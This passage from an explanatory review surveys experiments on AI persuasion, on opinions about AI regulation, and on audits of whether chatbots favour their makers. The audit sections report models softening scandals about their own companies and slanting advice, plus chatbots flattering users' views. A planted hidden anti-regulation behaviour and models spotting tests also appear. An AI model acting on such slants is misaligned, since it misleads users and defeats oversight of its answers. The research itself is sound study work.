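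This counts against the idea that AI mainly persuades people who pay little attention to politics. It is weaker evidence about weakly held opinions, because participants did not report how firmly they held their views on each topic. They also did not state a position before the conversation, so the researchers could not tell who had started near the middle. All four topics have also long been contested in American politics, and most people will have heard the main arguments before.

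The experiment was also too imprecise to rule out sizeable differences by political interest. In conversations with instructed models, the estimated effect was smaller for people more interested in politics. An average participant's odds of taking a given side were about 3.3 times as high when the model argued for that side as when it argued against it. The estimates imply a ratio of about 2.5 for people one standard deviation above average in political interest, and about 4.3 for people one standard deviation below. The pattern was reversed with models that behaved naturally, and neither result remained significant after the correction, so Aldahoul and colleagues treat both as noise. They may be right, but a difference of that size would matter a great deal to a campaign.

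One trait did make a significant difference. People moved about 6 percentage points less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers had expected no difference, and their pilot study had pointed the other way, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it. The result also seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that a candidate's opponents moved furthest. The answer format may partly explain the conflict. An opponent who goes from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale has moved a long way, but would still answer "oppose" if the only choices were "support" and "oppose".

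*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found some sign that familiarity with the issue itself matters. The researchers showed 2,004 Americans a page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages included an AI summary of about 100 words, taken from the results on that page, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale.

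Summaries of the benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the issue. The effect shrank by 0.19 points for each extra point of familiarity, also measured on a six-point scale, so someone who rated their familiarity at 5 would move 0.57 points less than someone who rated it at 2. That difference is larger than the average effect. Summaries of the harms moved attitudes by about the same amount regardless of familiarity. If attitudes on unfamiliar issues were easier to change in general, both kinds of summary should have had more influence on people who were less familiar with the issue.

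Xu and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with the topic after they had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand. People's answers may therefore reflect what they had just read. For instance, someone surprised by the summary might both change her attitude and decide she had known less than she thought.

People who trusted AI more were more influenced by the summaries on several measures, though Aldahoul and colleagues found no such difference. Lin and colleagues searched their data for traits associated with larger effects. The strongest predictor was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland, where effects were smaller on older people. They ran these searches after seeing the main results, so the findings are more useful as ideas to test than as evidence.

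### Knowledge and expertise

According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The traits in the Canadian and Polish searches included political interest and involvement, but no test of knowledge. In the British experiment comparing AI with human debaters, the AI's lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. As in the school-uniform debates, a larger lead doesn't show that these people were easier to persuade, because they could have moved further than those who knew more with both kinds of persuader or with neither.

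*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined persuasion on factual questions in physics, logic and probability. Participants with more experience in a subject were more confident and more often correct, but they were no better at resisting persuasion. Resistance seemed to depend more on a willingness to think carefully. These findings may not apply to political opinions, since being wrong about probability doesn't threaten people's values.

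### Strength and starting position

A person's starting position on an issue can easily be mistaken for how strongly they hold it. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI, compared with 9.4 overall. In their later work on petitions and other political actions, they found that the effects on attitudes came mainly from people who did not already support the cause, while those on behaviour came mainly from people who did.

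Part of the reason is that people who already agree strongly have less room to move. If the AI argues for a policy, someone who already scores 95 out of 100 can move at most 5 points toward it, however weak her opinion is, while someone who scores 20 can move up to 80. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate support for their first experiment, partly to avoid this problem.

Weak opinions probably cluster near the middle of the scale and firm ones near the ends. People with weak opinions will then seem easier to persuade than firm supporters, who have less room to move toward support, and may seem harder to persuade than firm opponents, who have more. A fair comparison needs people who give the same starting answer with different degrees of certainty, like Ana and Ben in the Bayesian example.

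### A test that would settle the question

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 Americans search results and an AI-generated podcast about one of six topics. Three were highly controversial, such as abortion, and three were moderately so, such as whether obesity is a disease. About 63% of people changed their answer on the moderate topics and 54% on the highly controversial ones. A simple calculation gives an interval of about −1 to 17 percentage points for this difference, so it could be due to chance. Their formal test compared the two kinds of topic on whether opinions became more favourable, rather than on how far people moved towards the side they heard, which their data could also show.

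Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues asked each participant how important the topic was to them and how certain they were. They put these answers online but did not analyse them in the paper. Hackenburg and colleagues also recorded confidence and importance in some of the British experiments. Anyone with access to the data could use these measures to begin testing whether weakly held opinions move further.

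A new experiment would first ask people for their opinion on several issues, how certain they are, and how much they have thought about each one. Asking again a few weeks later would show whose answers are stable. Chance would then decide who talks to a persuasive AI and who has a neutral conversation. With every answer scored so that higher numbers are closer to the AI's side, the analysis would fit an equation like this one:

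final answer = a + b × starting answer + c × AI + d × certainty + e × (AI × certainty)

Here "AI" is 1 for people who encountered the AI persuader and 0 for the control group. Certainty is measured from 0 to 10, c is the persuasive effect on someone with no certainty, and e is the change in that effect with each extra point of certainty. If c = 14 and e = −1, the AI would move a completely uncertain person by 14 points and a completely certain one by 4. If weakly held opinions move further, e should be below zero. Testing the effect separately in the certain and uncertain groups does not estimate e.

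The experiment would have to be large. If final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for starting answers, about 155 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 9 points. Detecting a 3-point difference in effect between the more certain half and the less certain half would take about 5,600 people, or 36 times as many. This is one reason why experiments that reliably show AI can persuade provide so little evidence about whom it persuades most. The researchers should also decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. Aldahoul and colleagues did this for their naturally behaving models, so their failure to find an effect was informative.

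Testing each person on several issues would separate the effect of holding an opinion weakly from the effect of being easy to persuade. If the same person moves further on issues where she is unsure than on those where she is certain, her general willingness to agree with a chatbot can't explain the difference.

People who are certain about an issue may still differ in other ways from those who aren't, and those differences could affect how far they move. To address this, researchers could choose an obscure issue and have a random half of participants study both sides a week before talking to the AI. If the AI then moved that half less, the earlier exposure to the arguments would be the cause. Including AI regulation among the issues would show whether people move further on it than on other subjects, and whether their uncertainty explains the difference.

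## Experiments on opinions about AI itself

Researchers have run far fewer persuasion experiments on opinions about AI than on opinions about subjects like immigration and taxes. Most of the AI experiments used written messages instead of chatbots, and only some measured opinions on regulation. The results give a first idea of which opinions about AI are easy to change.

### Written messages about AI

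*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a paragraph about AI and the environment, and the fifth read nothing. Two paragraphs explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the other two warned that AI might come to use as much electricity as a country like Ireland or the Netherlands. One version of each message cited a scientist, and the other cited a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment and said whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation.

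An American experiment from May 2024 used longer texts and a broader question. About 830 people read a mock news article on how AI would improve jobs, healthcare, safety and education, and about 880 read one on the harm it would do in the same areas. Another 1,330 read only a definition of AI. All three groups then said how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's development.

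The table converts both sets of results to a 0–100 scale.

| Message | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | +10.3 | −2.1, possibly chance |
| AI will harm the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | −14.7 | +2.7 |
| AI will improve people's lives (2024 article) | +6.7 | No reduction |
| AI will do harm (2024 article) | −13.3 | +3.5 |

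Beliefs about AI moved roughly four or five times as far as support for regulation, partly because the belief questions were about what people had just read, while people had to work out for themselves what it meant for regulation. Consistent with this explanation, the paragraph on energy savings in buildings raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 7.7 points, far more than it changed views on regulating AI companies.

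There is only weak evidence that good news about AI makes people want less regulation. Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that it does, but if the positive messages had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop as large as theirs about 7% of the time. Only the positive message that cited a news article had a statistically significant effect by itself. The positive article from 2024 did not reduce support for regulation, whereas warnings raised it in both experiments. Someone can believe that AI will save energy and still want rules for the companies that build it. In the environmental experiment, people who read no message rated their support for stricter regulation at about 71 out of 100 on average.

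These shifts of 2 to 4 points are smaller than the 6.1-point shift that GPT-4o's 200-word messages produced among British readers on ordinary policy issues. But GPT-4o's messages argued for a particular policy, while these texts described AI without mentioning regulation. The results are therefore no evidence that opinions on AI regulation are unusually easy to change, but they don't rule it out.

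The 2024 experiment also has a design flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more patient than the people in the control group, which weakens the comparison.

The length of a message seems to affect how much it changes opinion. In an earlier American experiment with one-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read a hopeful sentence, and 55% among those who read an alarming one.

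In the environmental experiment, people who read any of the four paragraphs rated themselves 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many had never thought about AI's energy use and its energy savings together. If so, some of them had no settled opinion before the experiment, and reading a paragraph easily changed their beliefs and made them realize how little they knew.

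Other experiments measured trust in AI or support for research. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) tested messages about scientific agreement on socially beneficial AI. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed. People who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn went with more support for AI research. The experiment randomised only who read the messages, so these later associations could partly reflect how hopeful people already were.

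In Germany, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) compared reading an article about AI with using a chatbot, and varied whether the material stressed risk or progress. Emphasizing progress increased trust in AI among the 862 people who read an article. Among the 868 people in the chatbot experiment, it affected evaluations only indirectly, by reducing fear. Neither result shows whether people would accept a different law.

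### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared dangers that campaigners for AI regulation could talk about. Researchers wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would be most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

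Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall. The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Losing a job or worrying about a child is much easier to picture.

This method ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure whether any of them changes an opinion. Even if all six themes made people more worried about AI, one would still rank last. Each theme also has only three messages, so a single low-scoring one can lower a theme's average substantially. Mental health scored well below zero, but would have scored about zero without one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality.

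People may also be wrong about what would make them act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an AI raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. Of the eight strategies tested, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. In focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because many saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most compelling message might therefore worry people more than it leads them to put pressure on politicians. The researchers also have a stake in the findings, because they want to mobilise the public.

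### An evening about human extinction

Arguments about extinction may persuade poorly in a short message, but they can change the views of people who have chosen to hear them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then spent 35 minutes drawing out the arguments and raising objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

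Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose by only 6 percentage points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the event's effect because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

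Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is the pattern you would expect if weakly held opinions move further. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates at the start, so they had about the same room to move, unlike the groups in many such comparisons. Random answering doesn't explain the pattern either, because nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. If upward and downward changes were equally likely, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512.

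But the survey had no control group, so it can't show how much people's answers would have changed without the talk. Someone who has spent an hour listening to a case for alarm may feel some pressure to sound alarmed, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and people surprised by the arguments may have remembered knowing less than they did. They asked people how confident they were before the talk, which is closer to a measure of attitude strength than familiarity is, but they broke down the changes by familiarity.

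The audience was also atypical. They had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys.

The similar starting estimates also suggest that the effect may not last. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates by 12 points, those who had already heard a lot about them should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, and newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably unusually worried already.

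The event also raised people's confidence, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among people who had known only a little. In the Bayesian model, these newcomers would leave with a different belief and hold it more firmly, so the next speaker would find them harder to persuade.

### Discussing chatbot policy with a chatbot

The most useful experiment on opinions about AI used chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics. Participants rated several policy proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

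Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, chatted about travel. The researchers supplied an opening message asking the model to be a "discussion partner". The model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. Conversations on the topic lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent between six and seven messages.

About half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem as human as possible, whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them, and whether they should use a person's past conversations without telling that person. The other proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy. None was about whether the government should regulate AI companies, but several chatbot proposals would affect how those companies run their products.

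| Result among people who discussed their topic | Chatbot policy | Other political issues |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in an individual's answers (0–10 scale) | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Share who said the conversation changed their views | 43.8% | 44.0% |

Individual answers on chatbot policy changed 38% more than answers on other issues, but people were no more likely to say that their views had changed. The larger change in answers looks like the best available evidence that opinions on AI are easier to move, although the self-reports don't support it.

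The 0.94 is easy to confuse with the 9.4-point effect in the British experiments, since the first is on a scale that runs to 10 and the second on one that runs to 100. The British figure measures movement towards the side the AI argued for, minus any such movement in the control group. The figures from Hewitt and colleagues measure how far individuals moved in either direction, with no adjustment for a control group. If one person goes from 6 to 8 and another from 6 to 4, the average individual change is 2 points, but the average opinion stays at 6.

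### How much of the change was noise

Suppose a woman's underlying view of a proposal is a 6 and never changes, but each time someone asks, she gives an answer that varies at random around 6. Call the standard deviation of her answers s. If she answers twice, the difference between her answers has a standard deviation of √2 × s, because both answers vary. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of a value, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. So:

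expected change = √2 × √(2/π) × s ≈ 1.13s

The expected change is 1.30 points if s = 1.15 and 0.94 points if s = 0.83. These match the published figures, even though the calculation assumes that nobody was persuaded. Neither value of s is large, since someone whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.15 would usually stay within about a point of her own average.

Answers about chatbot policy are likely to vary more at random than answers about the political proposals. One chatbot proposal concerns whether chatbots should explain the trade-offs on a topic by drawing on the user's national organisations, regardless of those organisations' human rights records. Most people have never considered this, and many would struggle to understand it. The political proposals include making federal election day a national holiday, which is easy to understand. People with a firm view of a familiar policy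 may also answer 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, from which a second answer can move in only one direction.

In practice, some of the change is probably noise and some is real. If real changes vary from person to person with a standard deviation r, centred on zero, the formula becomes:

expected change ≈ 0.80 × √(2s² + r²)

The table gives three combinations of noise and real change that each reproduce the published 1.30 and 0.94. In each cell, the first number is for chatbot policy and the second is for other issues.

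| Possible explanation | Noise (s) | Real change (r) | Average change the control group would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody really changed their mind | 1.15 and 0.83 | 0 and 0 | 1.30 and 0.94 |
| Real changes were equally large on both | 1.00 and 0.61 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.13 and 0.69 |
| Noise was equally large on both | 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.39 and 0.82 | 0.68 and 0.68 |

The control group's average changes would show which explanation is right, because people in that group had the same chance to answer inconsistently but talked about travel instead of the proposals. To estimate the real change, a researcher would have to subtract the square of the control group's average from the square of the treatment group's and multiply by π/2, which gives r². Subtracting the averages without squaring them gives 0.17 for chatbot policy and 0.25 for other issues in the row where the real changes are equally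 large, which wrongly suggests that people moved further on taxes and voting.

Hewitt and colleagues do not report separate control-group averages for chatbot policy and other issues. Their comparison with the control group combines both kinds of question and shows significantly more change among people who had discussed their topic. Noise therefore cannot explain all of the change, but the comparison does not show whether the discussions moved people further on chatbot policy than on other issues. Anyone could calculate the separate averages from the published data.

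Nearly identical shares of people said their views had changed, which is consistent with the explanation that the real changes were equally large. This result can't confirm that explanation, because a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones, and people don't always notice when their opinions shift.

If extra noise explains the gap, that would suggest that people hold their opinions on chatbot policy more loosely than their opinions on taxes, or that the questions about chatbot policy were more confusing. Converse and Achen disagreed over these same two explanations. The noise would not show that an argument moves opinions on chatbot policy further than opinions on taxes.

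### Learning or persuasion

The real change, whatever its size, may have been for the better. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing their results with deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and are then surveyed again. All 65 proposals came from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, so the researchers knew how informed discussion had moved opinion on each.

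Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant for both chatbot policy (p = 0.01) and the other issues (p = 0.02). Random answers are unlikely to produce this pattern, because they mostly cancel out in an average. If participants were spread evenly across topics, about 255 people discussed each one, and noise would typically shift a proposal's average by only about 0.1 points.

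Hewitt and colleagues see this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. Their argument depends on accepting deliberation as a fair way to change minds, because participants hear opposing views, learn new facts and decide for themselves. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, they may be doing something similar. People can accept this argument without agreeing on the right policy for taxes or chatbots.

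The control group showed no significant association with the polls, and the researchers infer that discussing the topic made the difference. As in the debate experiment on strong and weak topics, a significant result in only one group doesn't establish a difference between the groups, particularly when the other group is a third of the size. The control group also spent the conversation thinking about travel. Ten minutes of quiet thought about the proposals might have moved them in the same direction as the chatbot moved the others. Testing that would require another group that thought about the topic without a chatbot.

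Unlike deliberative polls, the chatbot conversations did not bring Democrats' and Republicans' average views closer together. Individual opinions also spread further apart after the conversations, by about 0.1 points in standard deviation, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a room full of people who disagree would. If so, an ordinary chatbot might strengthen the opinion each user already leans towards, which would make it a poor tool for moving the whole public to one side unless its maker trained it to behave differently.

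The researchers acknowledge several other limits:

- Two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons, so a chatbot that matches the polls may still be influencing people in a way they would reject.
- Somebody has to write the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and nobody can do so from a completely neutral position.
- The polls may be out of date. This matters most for AI, since the poll on chatbots took place in 2023.
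- All the participants were American, and the idea that deliberation is a fair standard comes from Western liberal democracy.
- A chatbot could sometimes give people better information than the poll did, and would then score badly for it.

A good overall match with the deliberative polls doesn't rule out a company influencing opinion on AI policy through its model. A model could follow the polls on 60 proposals and still steer people on the few that affect its maker's profits, and the association across all 65 would hardly weaken. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large mismatches individually, and consider those that would benefit the model's maker especially worrying. They found no significant overall difference between the six models on any topic after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is some evidence against a slant unique to one company, but comparing the models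 can't detect a slant that all six share.

### An AI that argues about AI

No published experiment appears to report how much an AI changes people's views when it argues for or against AI regulation. The large British experiments included AI regulation among hundreds of issues but combined the results across issues. Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots discuss rules for chatbots, but the chatbots didn't take a side. Other experiments did change people's beliefs about AI, but they used fixed texts rather than conversations.

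In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) had an AI supply arguments about AI without trying to promote either side. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from 66 experts' answers. After two, five and eight minutes, it picked a missing argument at random and asked whether people had considered it.

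In the first of two experiments, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot raised 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the bot increased the number of arguments each person used when it appeared as a moderator, but not when it appeared as an ordinary participant. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, most versions of the bot made participants feel that the discussion represented people's views less well.

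Vuk and colleagues found that a few short prompts from an AI can affect which arguments a group discusses. A bot that chose only arguments against regulation could use the same method. The study focused on the range of arguments people used, so its results don't show whether anyone changed their mind about AI in healthcare.

In the groups without a bot, four or five strangers came up with around 15 different arguments about AI in healthcare in ten minutes. Many people evidently have plenty of considerations about AI to draw on, even if they have never combined them into a firm opinion. That fits Zaller's account of weak opinions better than Converse's, and it means that a persuader on this subject would be addressing people who already have some arguments in mind.

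An experiment on AI regulation would also face a difficulty that experiments on taxes or immigration don't, because the persuader would be an example of its own subject. A fluent and helpful conversation might reassure people about AI whatever the chatbot said, while a strange or pushy one might alarm them. Hewitt and colleagues dealt with this by having the control group talk to a chatbot too, so that the experience of using one affected both groups. But a company's chatbot would influence its users through both its arguments and the experience of using it. To measure the two separately, researchers would need one group that hears an AI argue about regulation, one that chats with it about something else, and one that doesn't talk to an AI at all.

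## Whether AI models favour their makers, and whether a slant moves users

A chatbot that nobody has told to argue for a side can shift opinion on AI policy in its maker's favour only if its everyday answers lean that way. Auditors who put the same questions to models from several companies have found that some models are less critical of their own makers, usually by a small amount.

### An audit of embarrassing news stories

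Finke and Casper tested whether models play down scandals at the companies that built them. They gathered stories covering April 2024 to April 2026 from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where technology workers share links. An AI model rated how damaging and how controversial each story was. After removing duplicates, Finke and Casper kept at most 50 stories for each of seven companies. They added 17 that four experts on AI policy and journalism suggested, and 15 more about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had received little coverage. They could get the full text of 206 stories.

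Three models from each company, 21 in all, then answered questions about the stories. The 25 prompts resembled what a user might type, and included requests for a summary and questions about whether the article was accurate, whether to cancel a subscription and whether the company needed more regulation. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on tone, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers more favourable to the company. These judges showed no sign of favouring their own makers.

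Partiality is how much more favourable a model is to its maker than expected, given how bad the stories are and how favourable the model is to companies in general. In an invented example, other companies' models average 2.0 on stories about xAI and 2.4 on the rest, while xAI's model Grok averages 2.6 on the rest. Grok scores 0.2 points higher in general, so without partiality it would score 2.2 on stories about xAI. If it scores 2.8, the excess is 0.6 points. The scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, so the partiality is 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15.

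| Company | Partiality | 95% interval | Extra points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

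A partiality of 0.15 could come from a little softening in every answer or a lot in a few, so it does not mean that 15% of answers are biased. A partiality of 1 would require a model to describe its maker as favourably as possible and everyone else as unfavourably as possible, and few people would use such a product. The intervals for Alibaba, Meta and Google exclude anything much above 0.02.

A user could hardly notice a difference of a fifth of a point without comparing answers about several companies. Claude's partiality may come partly from expressing doubt about bad news. A keyword search flagged doubts about whether a story was genuine in 22% of Claude's answers about Anthropic and 9% of its answers about other companies. Such doubts can be reasonable when a story broke after a model's training data ended, but adjusting for this hardly changed the partiality figures. The two newest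 Claude models sometimes mentioned that Anthropic had made them and advised the user to allow for it, which no other model in the audit did.

At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. For OpenAI the difference was negligible, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.031 and the much older GPT-4o scoring 0.032. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

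### Investments, careers and grading

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked AI models questions whose answers should not depend on which company the user mentions, and changed only the company. In one question, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

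An investor might want an answer about that particular company, so the researchers also tried a question without this ambiguity. The user pasted a tweet that argued LLMs will not lead to artificial general intelligence and only tagged one company at the end. The user then asked how likely it was that any company would prove the tweet wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still leaned towards Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaned against Google.

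Another test shows how a model can slant an answer without stating anything false. An engineer with an interesting job is offered a better-paid but duller one at another company, and asks for research on how much an interesting job matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes the duller offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the engineer was thinking of leaving Anthropic. About 55% of its answers about an offer from Anthropic mentioned a possible conflict of interest. Most other models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time.

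OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI in only one task. In that task, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but each was labelled with the name of a different model. Claude Code preferred answers labelled as an Anthropic model's to those labelled as a comparable OpenAI model's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of questions.

Betley and colleagues developed their tasks mostly by trying them on Claude, so their results cannot be used to rank the companies. Both their study and Finke and Casper's found that Claude favours Anthropic and that Gemini does not favour Google. The two studies differ more on OpenAI. Its models may favour it too slightly for most of Betley and colleagues' tasks to detect, or may do so mainly when a user brings up a scandal.

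### What models say about regulating AI

AI companies share many interests, so their models might all be slanted towards AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked for such a slant in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. Compared with official records, the 11 models they tested overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Swapping an ordinary job title for an AI one, with everything else the same, raised the estimated salary by about 10%, while the real difference between such pairs was under 3%. When asked for five recommendations on what to study, what to invest in, which career to choose or what business to start, the models included AI in three-quarters of their lists.

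All 11 models overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries, so a user could not avoid the slant by switching to a competitor. But enthusiasm for AI as a career does not imply a position on AI regulation, since answers predicting that AI will transform the economy could just as easily support stricter rules.

In the two prompts closest to policy, Finke and Casper asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more and how regulators might respond. In one story, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic."

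Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example, and it is defensible, since the allegation came from a competitor. The answer would be evidence of bias if the same model supported more regulation after a similar allegation against OpenAI. Their partiality figures combine all 25 prompts, so they don't show the size of the slant on regulation.

No published audit appears to have tested systematically how models answer questions about legal liability for AI companies, licences for powerful models or a pause in development. General questions about regulation could miss a slant that appears only on particular bills. To test whether a model favours its maker, an auditor could describe the same bill several times, changing only which company it would cost the most. To look for a slant shared across the industry, she could compare a model's arguments about liability for AI companies with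 its arguments about liability for drug makers or airlines. She would also need to know what each company wants, because AI companies disagree about which laws to pass, and some rules hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself.

Developers can build a slant against regulation into a model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model that researchers deliberately made sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. A method for exposing hidden behaviours revealed a related but different behaviour in this model, which argued for deploying advanced AI rapidly and dismissed safety reviews. An auditor might therefore detect a model's slant without finding the subject that brings it out most clearly.

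### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids steering users towards an agenda, including by hiding relevant facts, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics. According to Betley and colleagues, it also rules out treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in its own right. In its document for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be careful about actions of its own that could cause the company reputational, legal, political or financial harm. Finke and Casper see a tension between these two instructions, and suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic add an explicit rule that their models should be impartial about their makers.

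xAI describes the aim for Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" system. DeepSeek says that it looks for biases in its models and reduces them, and Meta says that it works to reduce political bias. Finke and Casper found no discussion of conflicts of interest from either DeepSeek or Meta.

These promises did not predict the results of the audit. Grok favoured its maker the most, while the models from Google and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism, even though Finke and Casper could find nothing either company had published on the subject. Seven companies are too few to establish a pattern, but users can't rely on a written promise of neutrality.

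### Design, by-product or acquired goal

Finke and Casper suggest three explanations for why a model might protect its maker, and more than one could be true. The company may have designed it to do so. The slant may be an unintended result of training, for instance on documents in which employees speak well of their employer. Or the model may have acquired the goal by itself, because a company with a good reputation is more likely to keep running it.

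Deliberately slanting a model has a precedent. In February 2025, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged a change to Grok's hidden instructions that kept it from using sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A design choice can also produce an unintended slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on the social network X in which Grok explains a post. Grok supplied supporting context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers traced this to a single guideline X had given the model, but could not tell whether X had intended the effect.

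One way to tell the explanations apart is to give a model a false identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match company names with good and bad words. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its choices when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when told it was Google's Gemini. A model trained to favour OpenAI in particular should have kept more of that preference. Models also favoured an invented company when told that it had created them. Much of the favouritism in these older models therefore seems to depend on the identity the model is given.

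If that were the whole explanation, all seven companies' models should have been partial in Finke and Casper's audit, but only four companies' were. The prompts did not say who had made the model, which may be part of the reason. In the word test, GPT-4o did not significantly prefer its own name to Gemini's when it was not told its identity. Chatbot products usually have hidden instructions that name the maker, so they could be more partial than the audit suggests. Researchers could test this by repeating the audit with models that are told their true identity, a false one or none.

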